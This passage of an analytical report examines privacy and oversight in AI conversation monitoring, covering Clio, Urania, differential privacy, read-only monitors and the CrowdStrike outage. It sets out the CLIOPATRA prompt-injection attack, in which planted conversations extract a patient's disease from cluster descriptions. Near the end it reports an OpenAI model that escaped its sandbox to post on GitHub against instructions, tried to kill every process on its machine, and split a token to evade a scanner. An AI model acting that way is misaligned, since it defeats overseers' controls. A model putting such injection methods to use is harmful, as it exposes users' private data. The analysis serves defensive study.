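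OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a conversation, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Some of the real prompts Cox saw included such details. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. This summary sometimes reveals what the person used the chatbot for before and roughly where they live, which restores some of the link to the user that hiding the username removes.

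Privacy Filter, the model that OpenAI uses to redact text, detects eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that it found 98% of the personal details in a corrected version of a standard test. A filter that misses each detail independently 2% of the time would let at least one through in about 18% of conversations that contain ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). The rate for the contractors' material could be better, because OpenAI uses a specially trained version internally, or worse, because real chats are messier than test data.

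The filter also leaves in whatever falls outside its eight categories, which would include the sleeping tablets in Joan Pell's request for a forged letter. It might also leave in "Dr Osei", since its model card (OpenAI (2026)) lists uncommon names and references with titles among the things it can miss. It is more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data, so some groups of users may get less protection than others. OpenAI warns developers that the filter is "not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical and legal text. Human review would catch some of the filter's mistakes, but it would also show the unredacted text to another person.

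OpenAI didn't tell Cox where it informs users that people may read their chats, though it pointed to a help page after the article appeared. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that the company misled them about privacy. Anthropic also has people review conversations from users who have switched that setting on, and says it removes account identifiers first.

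### Summaries that quote

A monitor that gets cluster descriptions never sees a conversation, but the descriptions can still contain pieces of one. Mehta (2026) tested this in *CanaryBench* with 3,000 synthetic conversations, about 60% of which contained a "canary", an invented detail such as an email address or phone number. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained canaries, and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

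At least one canary appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters (96%). But only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked, because each description quoted just a few conversations. A company deciding whether a report is safe to publish needs the rate for clusters, and a user wondering about their own risk needs the rate for canaries.

Mehta then withheld every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and ran software that deleted anything formatted like an email address, phone number or postcode. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

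The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the deletion software also had patterns that matched the canaries. Mehta didn't test the two defences separately, but deletion probably accounts for most of the result, since all 32 remaining clusters still contained canaries. As Mehta acknowledges, pattern matching also misses descriptions that identify someone without a name or number, such as a developer's home town together with the date they announced their company.

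The simplest lesson from CanaryBench is that descriptions shouldn't quote users. Clio's don't, because a model writes them from summaries.

### CLIOPATRA

Rewriting doesn't help much if an attacker can influence what the model writes. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio, rather than attacking Anthropic's live system, and tried to extract one person's illness from its published descriptions. The 100 targets were invented patients or their carers who had each asked a chatbot about symptoms and mentioned a disease. The researchers mixed each target's conversation with 1,000 real ones from the public WildChat collection.

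Some private information remained after the first summary, before any attack. When one of Anthropic's small models wrote the summaries, 49 of the 100 still mentioned the disease, 53 the patient's gender and 22 the age. None of these details would usually identify someone alone, but together they might let an acquaintance recognise the patient.

The attacker had to know:

- the target's age, gender and one symptom
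- a list of 47 possible diseases, one of which the target had
- which models Clio used and its minimum cluster size
- the published cluster descriptions

The attack used a small number of accounts to plant conversations that mentioned the target's age, gender and symptom, so that Clio would probably put them in the target's cluster. These conversations also contained hidden instructions for the models to include the disease in the cluster's description, a technique called prompt injection.

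The attack exploited Clio's minimum cluster size of 50 conversations. The attacker planted 49 conversations. If the target's conversation joined them, the cluster reached 50 and Clio published its description. Otherwise, Clio dropped the cluster. The attacker could therefore be confident that a published description of this cluster included the target. In the version below, the attacker named a disease only when one appeared in a matching description, and otherwise gave no answer.

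| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for whom the attacker named a disease | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65 of 100 | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20 of 100 | 100% |
| Gemma | 19 of 100 | 100% |
| Claude | 17 of 100 | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models that Anthropic doesn't use for Clio. The Claude models leaked least, probably because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for them. But a leak rate of 17%, or 17 people in every 100, is still a serious failure for a system meant to protect everyone's medical history. A language model guessing from the same age, gender and symptom would have been right for only about 4 of those 17 people.

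The attack also worked on password-like access keys that invented programmers had given the chatbot. The attacker recovered 56 of 100 keys from Clio running on Claude. This test was easier because the programmers had asked the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly.

Clio's final privacy check didn't help. The researchers left it out of the main experiment and tested it separately on 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease to the attacker. It flagged none of them, even with a more powerful Claude model as the judge, and gave the top privacy score to more than half. The judge's stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that age and gender are common details. Anthropic's 2024 privacy test couldn't have revealed this weakness, because it relied on the same kind of judge.

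The judge's reasoning also has some merit. A stranger couldn't identify anyone from a description of a middle-aged man with a cough and a lung disease. The description leaks personal data only to someone who already knows part of the story, such as a colleague or a former partner. A check based only on the description can't account for who will read it or what they know.

### Would it work on Anthropic's system?

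The attack became much weaker as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it revealed the disease of 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Larger sets had more clusters, so the planted conversations were less likely to land in the target's cluster. Anthropic's 2026 research pilot used about 250,000 conversations per study.

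The 2% figure comes from two people out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few victims amount to a serious breach, because the attacker can be sure the answers are right. That is a reasonable standard for medical data, although at this scale the attack could add less, because a model that guessed from the same clues was right 53% of the time.

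The experiment also gave the attacker an advantage by always including the target's conversation. Anthropic draws a random sample, so the target's conversation might not be in it. Suppose users had 100 million conversations (an invented figure) during the study period and Anthropic sampled 250,000. Each conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of inclusion. The attacker would have to plant nearly 20,000 conversations to expect 49 in the sample, and would still fail 399 times out of 400 because the target's conversation wasn't there. Planting more wouldn't improve those odds. If the target had written about the illness in 30 separate conversations, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would rise to about 7%.

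Anthropic makes a similar argument in its August 2026 appendix. It adds that it publishes a study's period only afterwards, so the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when to do it or what the researchers were asking. These conversations would then have to form a tight enough cluster and pass both automated and human review. Anthropic considers this possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

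Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic's plan to give more outside researchers access weakens this argument. A researcher on a study, or someone they talk to, would know the question in advance and might guess the period. Anthropic does consider malicious researchers, and says that they can't run queries themselves and that its staff review every study design and test it on public data first. These precautions limit what a researcher can ask Clio to do, but they wouldn't stop a researcher from planting conversations through ordinary accounts.

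The researchers also argue that the volume of conversations is not much of an obstacle, since Anthropic's own misuse reports describe attackers who send very large numbers of them. Human reviewers may miss a careful attack. In one version, the attacker disguised the descriptions as ordinary requests on another subject. With Claude models, this worked almost as often as the undisguised version (25% of targets versus 26%), and only about 15% of the descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms.

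Anthropic's argument seems strong for an attacker who has one chance to expose a particular person, but it is weaker for one with inside knowledge, many accounts and a long list of possible victims. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that this will be enough without a formal guarantee. One of them, Kairouz, helped design Urania, Google's alternative to Clio, which offers such a guarantee.

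### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the cluster descriptions from its research pilot, Anthropic also had outsiders attack them. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the descriptions, $1,000 of Claude credits and a threat model, which states what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or cause any of the harms listed in the threat model.

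The current version of the threat model lists four harms:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation
- linking an identifiable organisation to an activity it hasn't made public

An attack can leak personal data without narrowing the search to one person. Narrowing it to twenty people who like swimming would be a minor concern, but narrowing it to twenty people who want advice on ending a relationship would be more serious.

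Anthropic assumes that the attacker knows how Clio works, has access to the best AI models and will search social media and public records. That is a demanding standard in most respects. The Imperial team identified nobody, though it did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description included distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a violation, since the link revealed nothing about any particular user.

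The audit is good evidence that this release was safe from people who only read it. It provides little evidence about CLIOPATRA, because its threat model assumes planted conversations are impractical and the team started work after Anthropic had collected the data. Anthropic had also reviewed every cluster by hand, so the result applies to Clio plus human review and may not hold for a monitor that sends out new descriptions every day without that review.

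In response to the audit, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. This should also make planting harder, since an attacker would need more accounts, but it will hide more small groups from researchers.

### Recovering a withheld number

Withholding small groups can also fail without any hacking. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations that Clio has sorted by user frustration. The published figures are 70% "low" and 29% "medium", and the software withholds "high" because the group is too small. Since the three categories cover every conversation, anyone can work out that exactly one user was highly frustrated (100 − 70 − 29 = 1).

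This is the same kind of subtraction that exposed the engineer's salary in the EDPB's example. Anthropic doesn't consider it a privacy harm by itself, because nobody can tell which user was frustrated. It would become one if a reader could identify the remaining person in some other way.

Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add accounts to a group to get it past a minimum size, such as the 100 users in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use. If 99 of the 100 users were the attacker's own accounts, the attacker could subtract their known activity from the total, leaving only the target's. The researchers haven't tried this, and getting 99 accounts into the same group as a particular person could be difficult. But a minimum group size protects people only if the others in the group are real and independent of the attacker.

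A company can stop the simple version by rounding the percentages or by also withholding "medium", which loses a figure that was safe to publish. A more general solution is to add a small random number to every count, so that subtraction no longer gives an exact answer. Differential privacy is a rule for deciding how much randomness is needed.

### How differential privacy works

Take a set of conversations D, and a second set D′ that is identical except that one conversation is missing. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, turns either set into a published result. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

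P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same is true with D and D′ swapped. Informally, whatever the published result reveals, the company could have published almost the same thing without that conversation. The number ε (epsilon) sets how much the probabilities may differ (by a factor of at most 2.7 when ε = 1), and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, often around one in a million, for cases where the factor doesn't hold.

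For a simple count, a company can satisfy the rule with δ = 0 by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution. The most likely amount of noise is zero, and each step further from zero is less likely than the previous one by a factor of e^ε. Suppose the true number of medical letters is 412 and the noise is 3, so the company publishes 415. Without Pell's letter, the true number would have been 411, and the company would have published 415 only if the noise were 4, which is 2.7 times less likely than 3 when ε = 1. So someone who sees 415 learns very little about whether Pell's letter was in the data.

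Unlike a minimum group size, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. If the attacker planted 49 conversations or controls 99 accounts, those are in both D and D′, which still differ only in the target.

The guarantee weakens as a company publishes more results from the same data. Two results with ε = 1 each, for example, have a combined ε of 2. A monitor that reports every day on overlapping data would therefore weaken the guarantee quickly unless it added more noise to each report.

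### What it costs a monitor

The same inequality limits how well anyone can detect a single case from the published results. Suppose an analyst raises an alarm whenever the result falls in some set S. If D includes a harmful conversation and D′ doesn't, then P[M(D) ∈ S] is the true positive rate and P[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

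With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate can't exceed 0.27%. The analyst would miss the harmful conversation at least 997 times out of 1,000. Better software can't change this, because the limit applies to every possible test.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
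| 5 | 15% |
| 7 | No limit |

A true positive rate of 90% would require an ε of at least 6.8 (the natural logarithm of 900). At that level, one person's conversation could make some results 900 times as likely, so the guarantee would give that person very little protection.

If differential privacy stops an employer from learning whether an employee's conversation is in the data, it also stops a safety analyst from learning whether a forger's is. Better mathematics could not remove this limitation, because both are running the same test.

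The limit applies only to what people can learn from the published results. A classifier could still read Pell's request and refuse it before any noise is added. The limit also weakens quickly for groups, so differential privacy that hides one forger may not hide a spammer with hundreds of accounts. Each person removed multiplies the limit by e^ε, so for k people (and δ = 0) the true positive rate is at most e^(kε) times the false positive rate. With ε = 1 and 0.1% false positives, the true positive rate can reach about 2% for three people and 40% for six, and there is no limit for seven or more.

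### Known and new categories

When a monitor counts something specified in advance, differential privacy barely reduces accuracy. At ε = 1, the noise in a count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and 97% of the time it changes the count by 3 or less. A weekly count of 412 medical letters would vary by about 20 by chance, so nobody would notice the noise.

That calculation assumes each person contributes only one conversation. If each person may contribute up to ten, a company needs about ten times as much noise to hide everything a person does. Even then, the noise would be about 14, which is smaller than the weekly variation in this example.

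Discovering a new category is harder, because its existence can itself reveal something. If only one user has ever asked about a rare disease, a report that lists the disease with a count of "about 2" has already exposed that user, however noisy the count is. The software must therefore withhold any new category whose noisy count isn't high enough. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use a method with this threshold, rounded up to a whole number:

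(1/ε) × ln[(e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1)δ)]

For ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold is 14. The software adds noise to the count before comparing it with the threshold, so the cut-off isn't sharp.

| People who mention a new category | Chance that it appears in the report |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 1 in 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 14 | 27% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

A threshold of 14 is lower than the minimum group sizes of 25, 50 or 100 elsewhere in this report, so differential privacy doesn't have to hide more new categories than those rules do. But the threshold rises if each person can contribute more, reaching 66 if everyone may mention up to five categories.

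### Urania

These methods work on counts and fixed lists, whereas Clio publishes sentences that a model has written freely. Urania produces descriptions of clusters with a differential privacy guarantee. It works like this:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summaries into lists of numbers, as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, and the software assigns each conversation to the nearest one.
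3. The software adds noise to each cluster's size and skips the clusters that seem too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200.
5. The software counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common ones.
6. A model writes the description from those keywords alone.

The last step is the main protection because the model that writes the description never reads conversations or summaries of them. Hidden instructions in a planted conversation therefore can't reach it. At most, the planted conversation can influence a few keyword counts.

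Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured what share of the topics in the simplified Clio's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. The total ε below is the sum over all steps, including keyword selection.

| Liu and colleagues' name for the setting | Total ε | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
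| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The "high privacy" setting loses more than nine-tenths of the topics, even though its ε of 5 gives much weaker privacy than the ε of 1 that Google uses for its Recorder app. Urania produced about 3,700 clusters at the lowest privacy setting but only about 300 at the highest. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the clustering step, which finds fewer usable centres as the noise increases, and suggest that a better algorithm might help. They also suspect that the loss affects some subjects more than others. When ε fell from 17 to 14, the number of descriptions dropped by 11% but the share of topics preserved dropped by more than a third, which suggests that some kinds of conversation disappeared entirely.

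Urania did better on other measures. A language model compared the two systems' descriptions with the original conversations and chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the restriction to common keywords can make descriptions more focused. But both systems' descriptions scored poorly, averaging less than 1.4 out of 5 when the model rated each system separately.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The Clio-like system described the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania's description, "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", left out Russian, possibly because the word wasn't on its keyword list. The same thing could easily happen with a new kind of fraud. If the list contains "letter" and "medication" but nothing about forgery, the description of a cluster of forgers would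 probably read like a description of receptionists. The software can build its list from the private conversations, but a word must pass a threshold like the one above to be included.

It is also hard to measure how much privacy users get in return. Liu and colleagues ran a simple test with up to 100 synthetic conversations, in which an attacker tried to tell whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.58 against the Clio-like system and 0.53 against Urania, a small difference. CLIOPATRA later showed that an attacker who plants conversations can do much better against Clio-like systems than this test suggests.

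Annamalai and colleagues ran their own attack against a version of Urania that they had set up to be as vulnerable as possible.

| Models running the system | Attacker's answers that were right, Clio copy | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |

An ε of 25 gives almost no privacy guarantee in theory, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion. In practice, the noise made the attacker wrong about half the time or more, because Urania sometimes named a disease that nobody in the cluster had mentioned. This protects patients, who can plausibly deny having the disease, but a safety analyst reading the same description also can't tell whether anyone mentioned it.

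Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. If someone discusses an illness in 30 conversations, the ε for that person can be up to 30 times as large, and the guarantee may offer little protection. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work. They also point out that differential privacy for published results doesn't protect the conversations a company still stores. Differential privacy wouldn't have kept Pell's letter from a contractor who reads the chats directly.

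## Why stop a monitor from changing anything?

A monitor with read-only access can't tamper with evidence, interfere with what it is judging or carry out an attacker's orders, and it is less likely to break the system it watches. It can see as much as a monitor with write access, but it can't stop anything. This limitation matters little when a monitor looks for patterns in last month's conversations, but much more when it watches AI agents that can do damage in minutes.

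### Logs that nobody can edit

Suppose the company bans Pell and she appeals, saying she only asked for a template. The log can settle the dispute only if both sides trust that nobody has altered it. If the monitor that flagged her can also edit the log, a bug in the monitor or someone using its login could have changed the text. Giving the monitor read-only access removes that possibility, but an administrator or an intruder could still have changed the log.

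An append-only log protects against them too. Software can add entries to it but can't change or remove existing ones. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, lists ways to protect logs, including write-once media, storage on a separate machine and cryptography. In the copy on myctrl.tools, a recordable disc counts as write-once, but a USB drive with a write-protection switch doesn't. According to the NIST text in STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, a separate machine helps because an intruder who takes over the watched system doesn't automatically control its records.

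One common cryptographic method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from text, and changing a single letter changes the fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who alters entry 40 must also rewrite entry 41 and everything after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that, but the change would be detectable if the company regularly gives the latest fingerprint to an outsider.

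Separation of duties means that no one person controls both an activity and the record of it. For example, an employee who can open users' conversations shouldn't be able to delete the log entry showing that she opened one. UpGuard, a security vendor, advises companies to ask their suppliers who can delete logs and whether the people who manage the logs also run the rest of the system.

Append-only logs can conflict with privacy, since a company that writes conversations to one can't delete them after, say, 30 days. The usual answer is to log decisions instead of text. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends keeping the references and details needed to review an agent's actions while minimising private content. The log might record that the monitor flagged conversation 8812 as a possible forgery at 21:14, along with the conversation's fingerprint. After the company deleted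 the conversation, the log would still prove that the monitor had flagged it, but it wouldn't show whether the flag was correct.

### Judging its own work

A monitor that changes what it watches also measures its own effects. Suppose it blocks every medical letter it classifies as forged, and a month later it finds no forgeries in the chatbot's letters. Either the blocking works or the monitor is missing forgeries, and we can't tell which from the monitor's own figures.

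The company also loses a way to check whether the monitor was right to block a letter. No pharmacist will phone about a letter that was never written, so the monitor may block honest receptionists' requests without anyone finding out. If the monitor only reports, complaints and phone calls can later show which of its flags were right, but some pharmacies will receive forged letters in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to run a new monitor in report-only mode for a few weeks and let it block only if its flags prove accurate.

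Human auditors have the same problem. An auditor who fixes a company's deletion software will be checking her own repairs the next year, and she will have a reason to conclude that they work.

### The CrowdStrike update

The best-known case of a monitor breaking what it was protecting is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program that watches business computers for attacks, and crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines, banks and hospitals were among those hit, and Channel Dive puts the cost to Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after only 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike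 blames outage on content configuration update*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. Falcon's detection rules for one kind of system activity could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules, including those used in CrowdStrike's tests, accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. The July update contained the first rule that needed the 21st value. When Falcon tried to read it, it read past the end of its list and the computer crashed.

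The fatal error was a read, so taking away Falcon's power to change files wouldn't have prevented it. The crash was so severe because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the whole machine. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and carry on, but a failure in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

An AI company faces a similar choice about where to put its monitor. If every request must pass through the monitor before the model answers, a crash either stops the service or lets requests through unchecked, depending on the design. If the monitor reads a copy of the traffic, it can crash without users noticing. Read-only access is therefore not enough to make a monitor safe, because a monitor that changes nothing can still bring down a system that has to wait for it.

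Falcon ran in the kernel so that it could watch programs start and files change, and block malicious software before it ran. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of tools that let security products run outside the kernel. Channel Dive describes the wider project as still in its early stages and quotes experts on its possible drawbacks. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist, says that a monitor outside the kernel detects a new program only after it has started, which may be too late if the program does its damage quickly. Malware could also disable the monitor more easily, since both would have the same level of privilege.

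CrowdStrike also now releases new detection rules to a small group of machines first, and to wider groups only if nothing goes wrong. That would be a sensible precaution for any AI monitor that can block requests, because a bad rule could otherwise shut out every user at once.

### Instructions hidden in the text

Unlike Falcon's rules, a monitor built on a language model can be manipulated by instructions that strangers put in the text it reads. For example, Pell could add a line to her request saying that it is part of an authorised test and that any reviewer should rate it harmless.

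*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it examines as one stream of text, and nothing inside the model firmly separates the two. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the material, or mark where the material begins, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed, and recommends non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do.

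The post endorses the rule that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Pell has no right to suspend other people's accounts or delete their records. A monitor reading her text shouldn't be able to do so either, because she might be directing it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) leads to the same conclusion. Until developers can reliably detect hidden instructions, it allows an unsupervised agent at most two of these three properties:

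- It processes text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A monitor that reads users' conversations needs the first two, so it has to either give up the third or work under human supervision.

A monitor that gives up the third property loses outside communication as well as write access. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that attackers can steal data from any system that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Permission to open web pages is enough, because a hijacked monitor could put part of a conversation into the address of a page the attacker controls. The safest monitor can therefore send its reports only to one fixed place.

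*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (Luo, Piet and Wagner, 2026) describes such a tool. An analyst asks a question in plain English, and a language model reads sample log entries and writes a short program to search the full log. Attackers may have written some of those entries, so the program runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't use the network, save files or start other programs.

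Removing a monitor's power to act limits the damage from hidden instructions but doesn't make its findings trustworthy. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a planted entry could still make the program return a plausible but wrong answer. Similarly, an attacker who can't make a read-only monitor delete evidence may still get it to report that nothing is wrong. The attack on a copy of Clio showed that planted conversations can also put private details into the monitor's report.

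### When a report comes too late

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, which the company uses for internal messages. The instructions for the public benchmark the model was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

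A report could have prevented this if someone had read it within the hour, but other actions leave no time to respond. In a later test, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command happened to time out, but if it had worked, it would have finished before anyone could open an alert.

Many reports also go unread. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of security teams by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, which found that 42% of organisations collect all their data in a central monitoring system with no plan to retrieve or analyse it. In its guide, OpenAI tells businesses to write down, for each agent they deploy, who responds to an incident, how to stop the agent and what must happen before it can resume.

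### Reporting, pausing and blocking

As a middle course between only reporting and blocking, a monitor can send a request to a separate component that pauses the agent until a person decides what to do. This component can be a simple program without a language model. It accepts only one kind of message, such as "pause session 8812", and can't edit or delete anything. It never reads the conversation, so instructions hidden there can't reach it directly.

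| | Report only | Separate component that can pause | Monitor that blocks directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a detected harm stops | Until a person reads the report and acts | Until the monitor notices, usually seconds or minutes | None, if the monitor checks each action first |
| Harm from a false alarm | A reviewer's time, and some of an innocent user's privacy | The same, plus interrupted work | A refused request, a failed task or a lost account |
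| Damage if an attacker controls the monitor | False or missing reports | The same, plus needless pauses | The same, plus anything the blocking controls allow |

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. A harmful session does its damage in five minutes, and a person takes half an hour to respond to an alarm.

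With reports alone, all 9 correct alarms arrive too late. If the monitor can have a session paused within a minute, it stops all 9 harmful sessions, but about 100 innocent ones each wait half an hour, or 50 hours in total. Direct blocking also stops the 9 harmful sessions, but it ends the 100 or so innocent tasks. Pausing looks like the best choice here, provided that someone responds to the alarms. If nobody does, harmful and innocent sessions all stay paused, whereas with reports alone they would all continue.

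The pausing component can also limit the damage from a faulty or hijacked monitor. It might require human approval to pause more than 300 sessions a day, so that a bad update would interrupt 3% of the company's work instead of all of it. An attacker could exploit this limit by setting off 300 false alarms before starting the real attack, so the component should alert someone when the limit is reached.

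After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI gave its monitor the power to pause sessions. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, and if it finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI doesn't give a false positive rate, but says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

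One weakness of this arrangement is that the alert goes to the user, who probably wants the work finished. Meta warns that people may approve a warning without reading it. Separation of duties would suggest that someone else should decide how to handle serious alarms. Pausing the agent also may not contain everything it has started. OpenAI's guide says that ending a task may leave its access credentials valid in another service, so responders have to revoke them separately.

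Anthropic doesn't ban anyone over a Clio cluster until staff have reviewed the conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues note that its separate safety classifiers do block harmful conversations. This difference makes sense because a cluster is weak evidence about any one person, a ban is a severe penalty, and a spam network usually does little extra harm in the day or two that a review takes. A classifier assesses a single conversation, and a mistaken block may have only a minor effect, such as denying a Dungeons & Dragons player one answer about a paladin's sword.

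Another drawback of blocking is that it shows the person or agent being monitored what the monitor can detect. In another of OpenAI's incidents, a scanner blocked the long-running model for including an access token, a kind of password, in its code. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the code ran, so that the scanner never saw the whole token. A silent report wouldn't have shown the model what the scanner could detect, but it also wouldn't have stopped the first attempt.

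For some actions, a company doesn't need to choose among the three arrangements, because it can restrict the agent instead of giving the monitor more power. OpenAI's guide advises against relying only on a reviewing model to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. If an agent should never spend more than £500, the payment system can reject larger amounts without a monitor reading anything.

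## How reliable are findings that cannot be checked against the records?

Findings that cannot be checked against the records are fairly reliable about what many people do, and much less reliable about how often something goes wrong. A researcher who receives only totals can check the arithmetic, but not whether the software classified the conversations correctly or whether the company picked a fair sample of them.

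Anthropic's 2026 research pilot is the best case to study because outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR took part and Anthropic published a frank account of the problems. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received only clusters and tallies.

### One finding from each team

In the Stanford study *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how much was at stake in the tasks people gave Claude. Of the conversations that contained a task, 56% fell into the top two of four levels, "consequential" and "high stakes". Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

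Anthropic (2026) wrote in its summary that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. The correct share is about 37% (0.66 × 0.56), because 34% of the conversations contained no task and 56% of the rest involved a consequential one. Readers can find this mistake because the paper gives both figures. Mistakes in the labels are much harder to find, since readers cannot check them against the conversations.

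The Oxford team studied how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when Claude refused or disagreed.

METR studied programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared that estimate with the time the task actually took. The early results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones.

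### Questions that went wrong

A badly worded question can sort conversations into categories that misrepresent them. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks to address this. The outside teams couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review before they could see it. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers.

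The Stanford team tested each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first, Claude's answers matched the researchers' only 56% of the time, so the team revised the wording until all the answers matched. A perfect score on ten conversations is weak evidence of accuracy, because a question that Claude answers correctly only 74% of the time would get one about once in 20 tries (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The real accuracy could also be lower than the test suggests because the researchers had adjusted the wording to fit those same ten conversations.

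They then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread over the available categories. The question about stakes scored 0.75, where 1 is perfectly even. This test detects a question that nearly always gets the same answer, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since labels chosen at random would score 1.

WildChat also contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic. Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude data. Suppose a team asks whether the user is pretending to be someone else. On WildChat, the question would mostly pick out role-play, and the researchers could confirm that by reading the chats. On Claude data, it might group Joan Pell's forged letter with a letter that a receptionist drafted for a doctor to sign, and the researchers couldn't tell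 from the category's name that the two had been mixed.

Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because its staff strongly suspected that the wording had caused misleading cluster descriptions. They reviewed every cluster before sharing it, so they could notice descriptions that looked wrong. A faulty question that produced plausible descriptions would probably have passed the same review.

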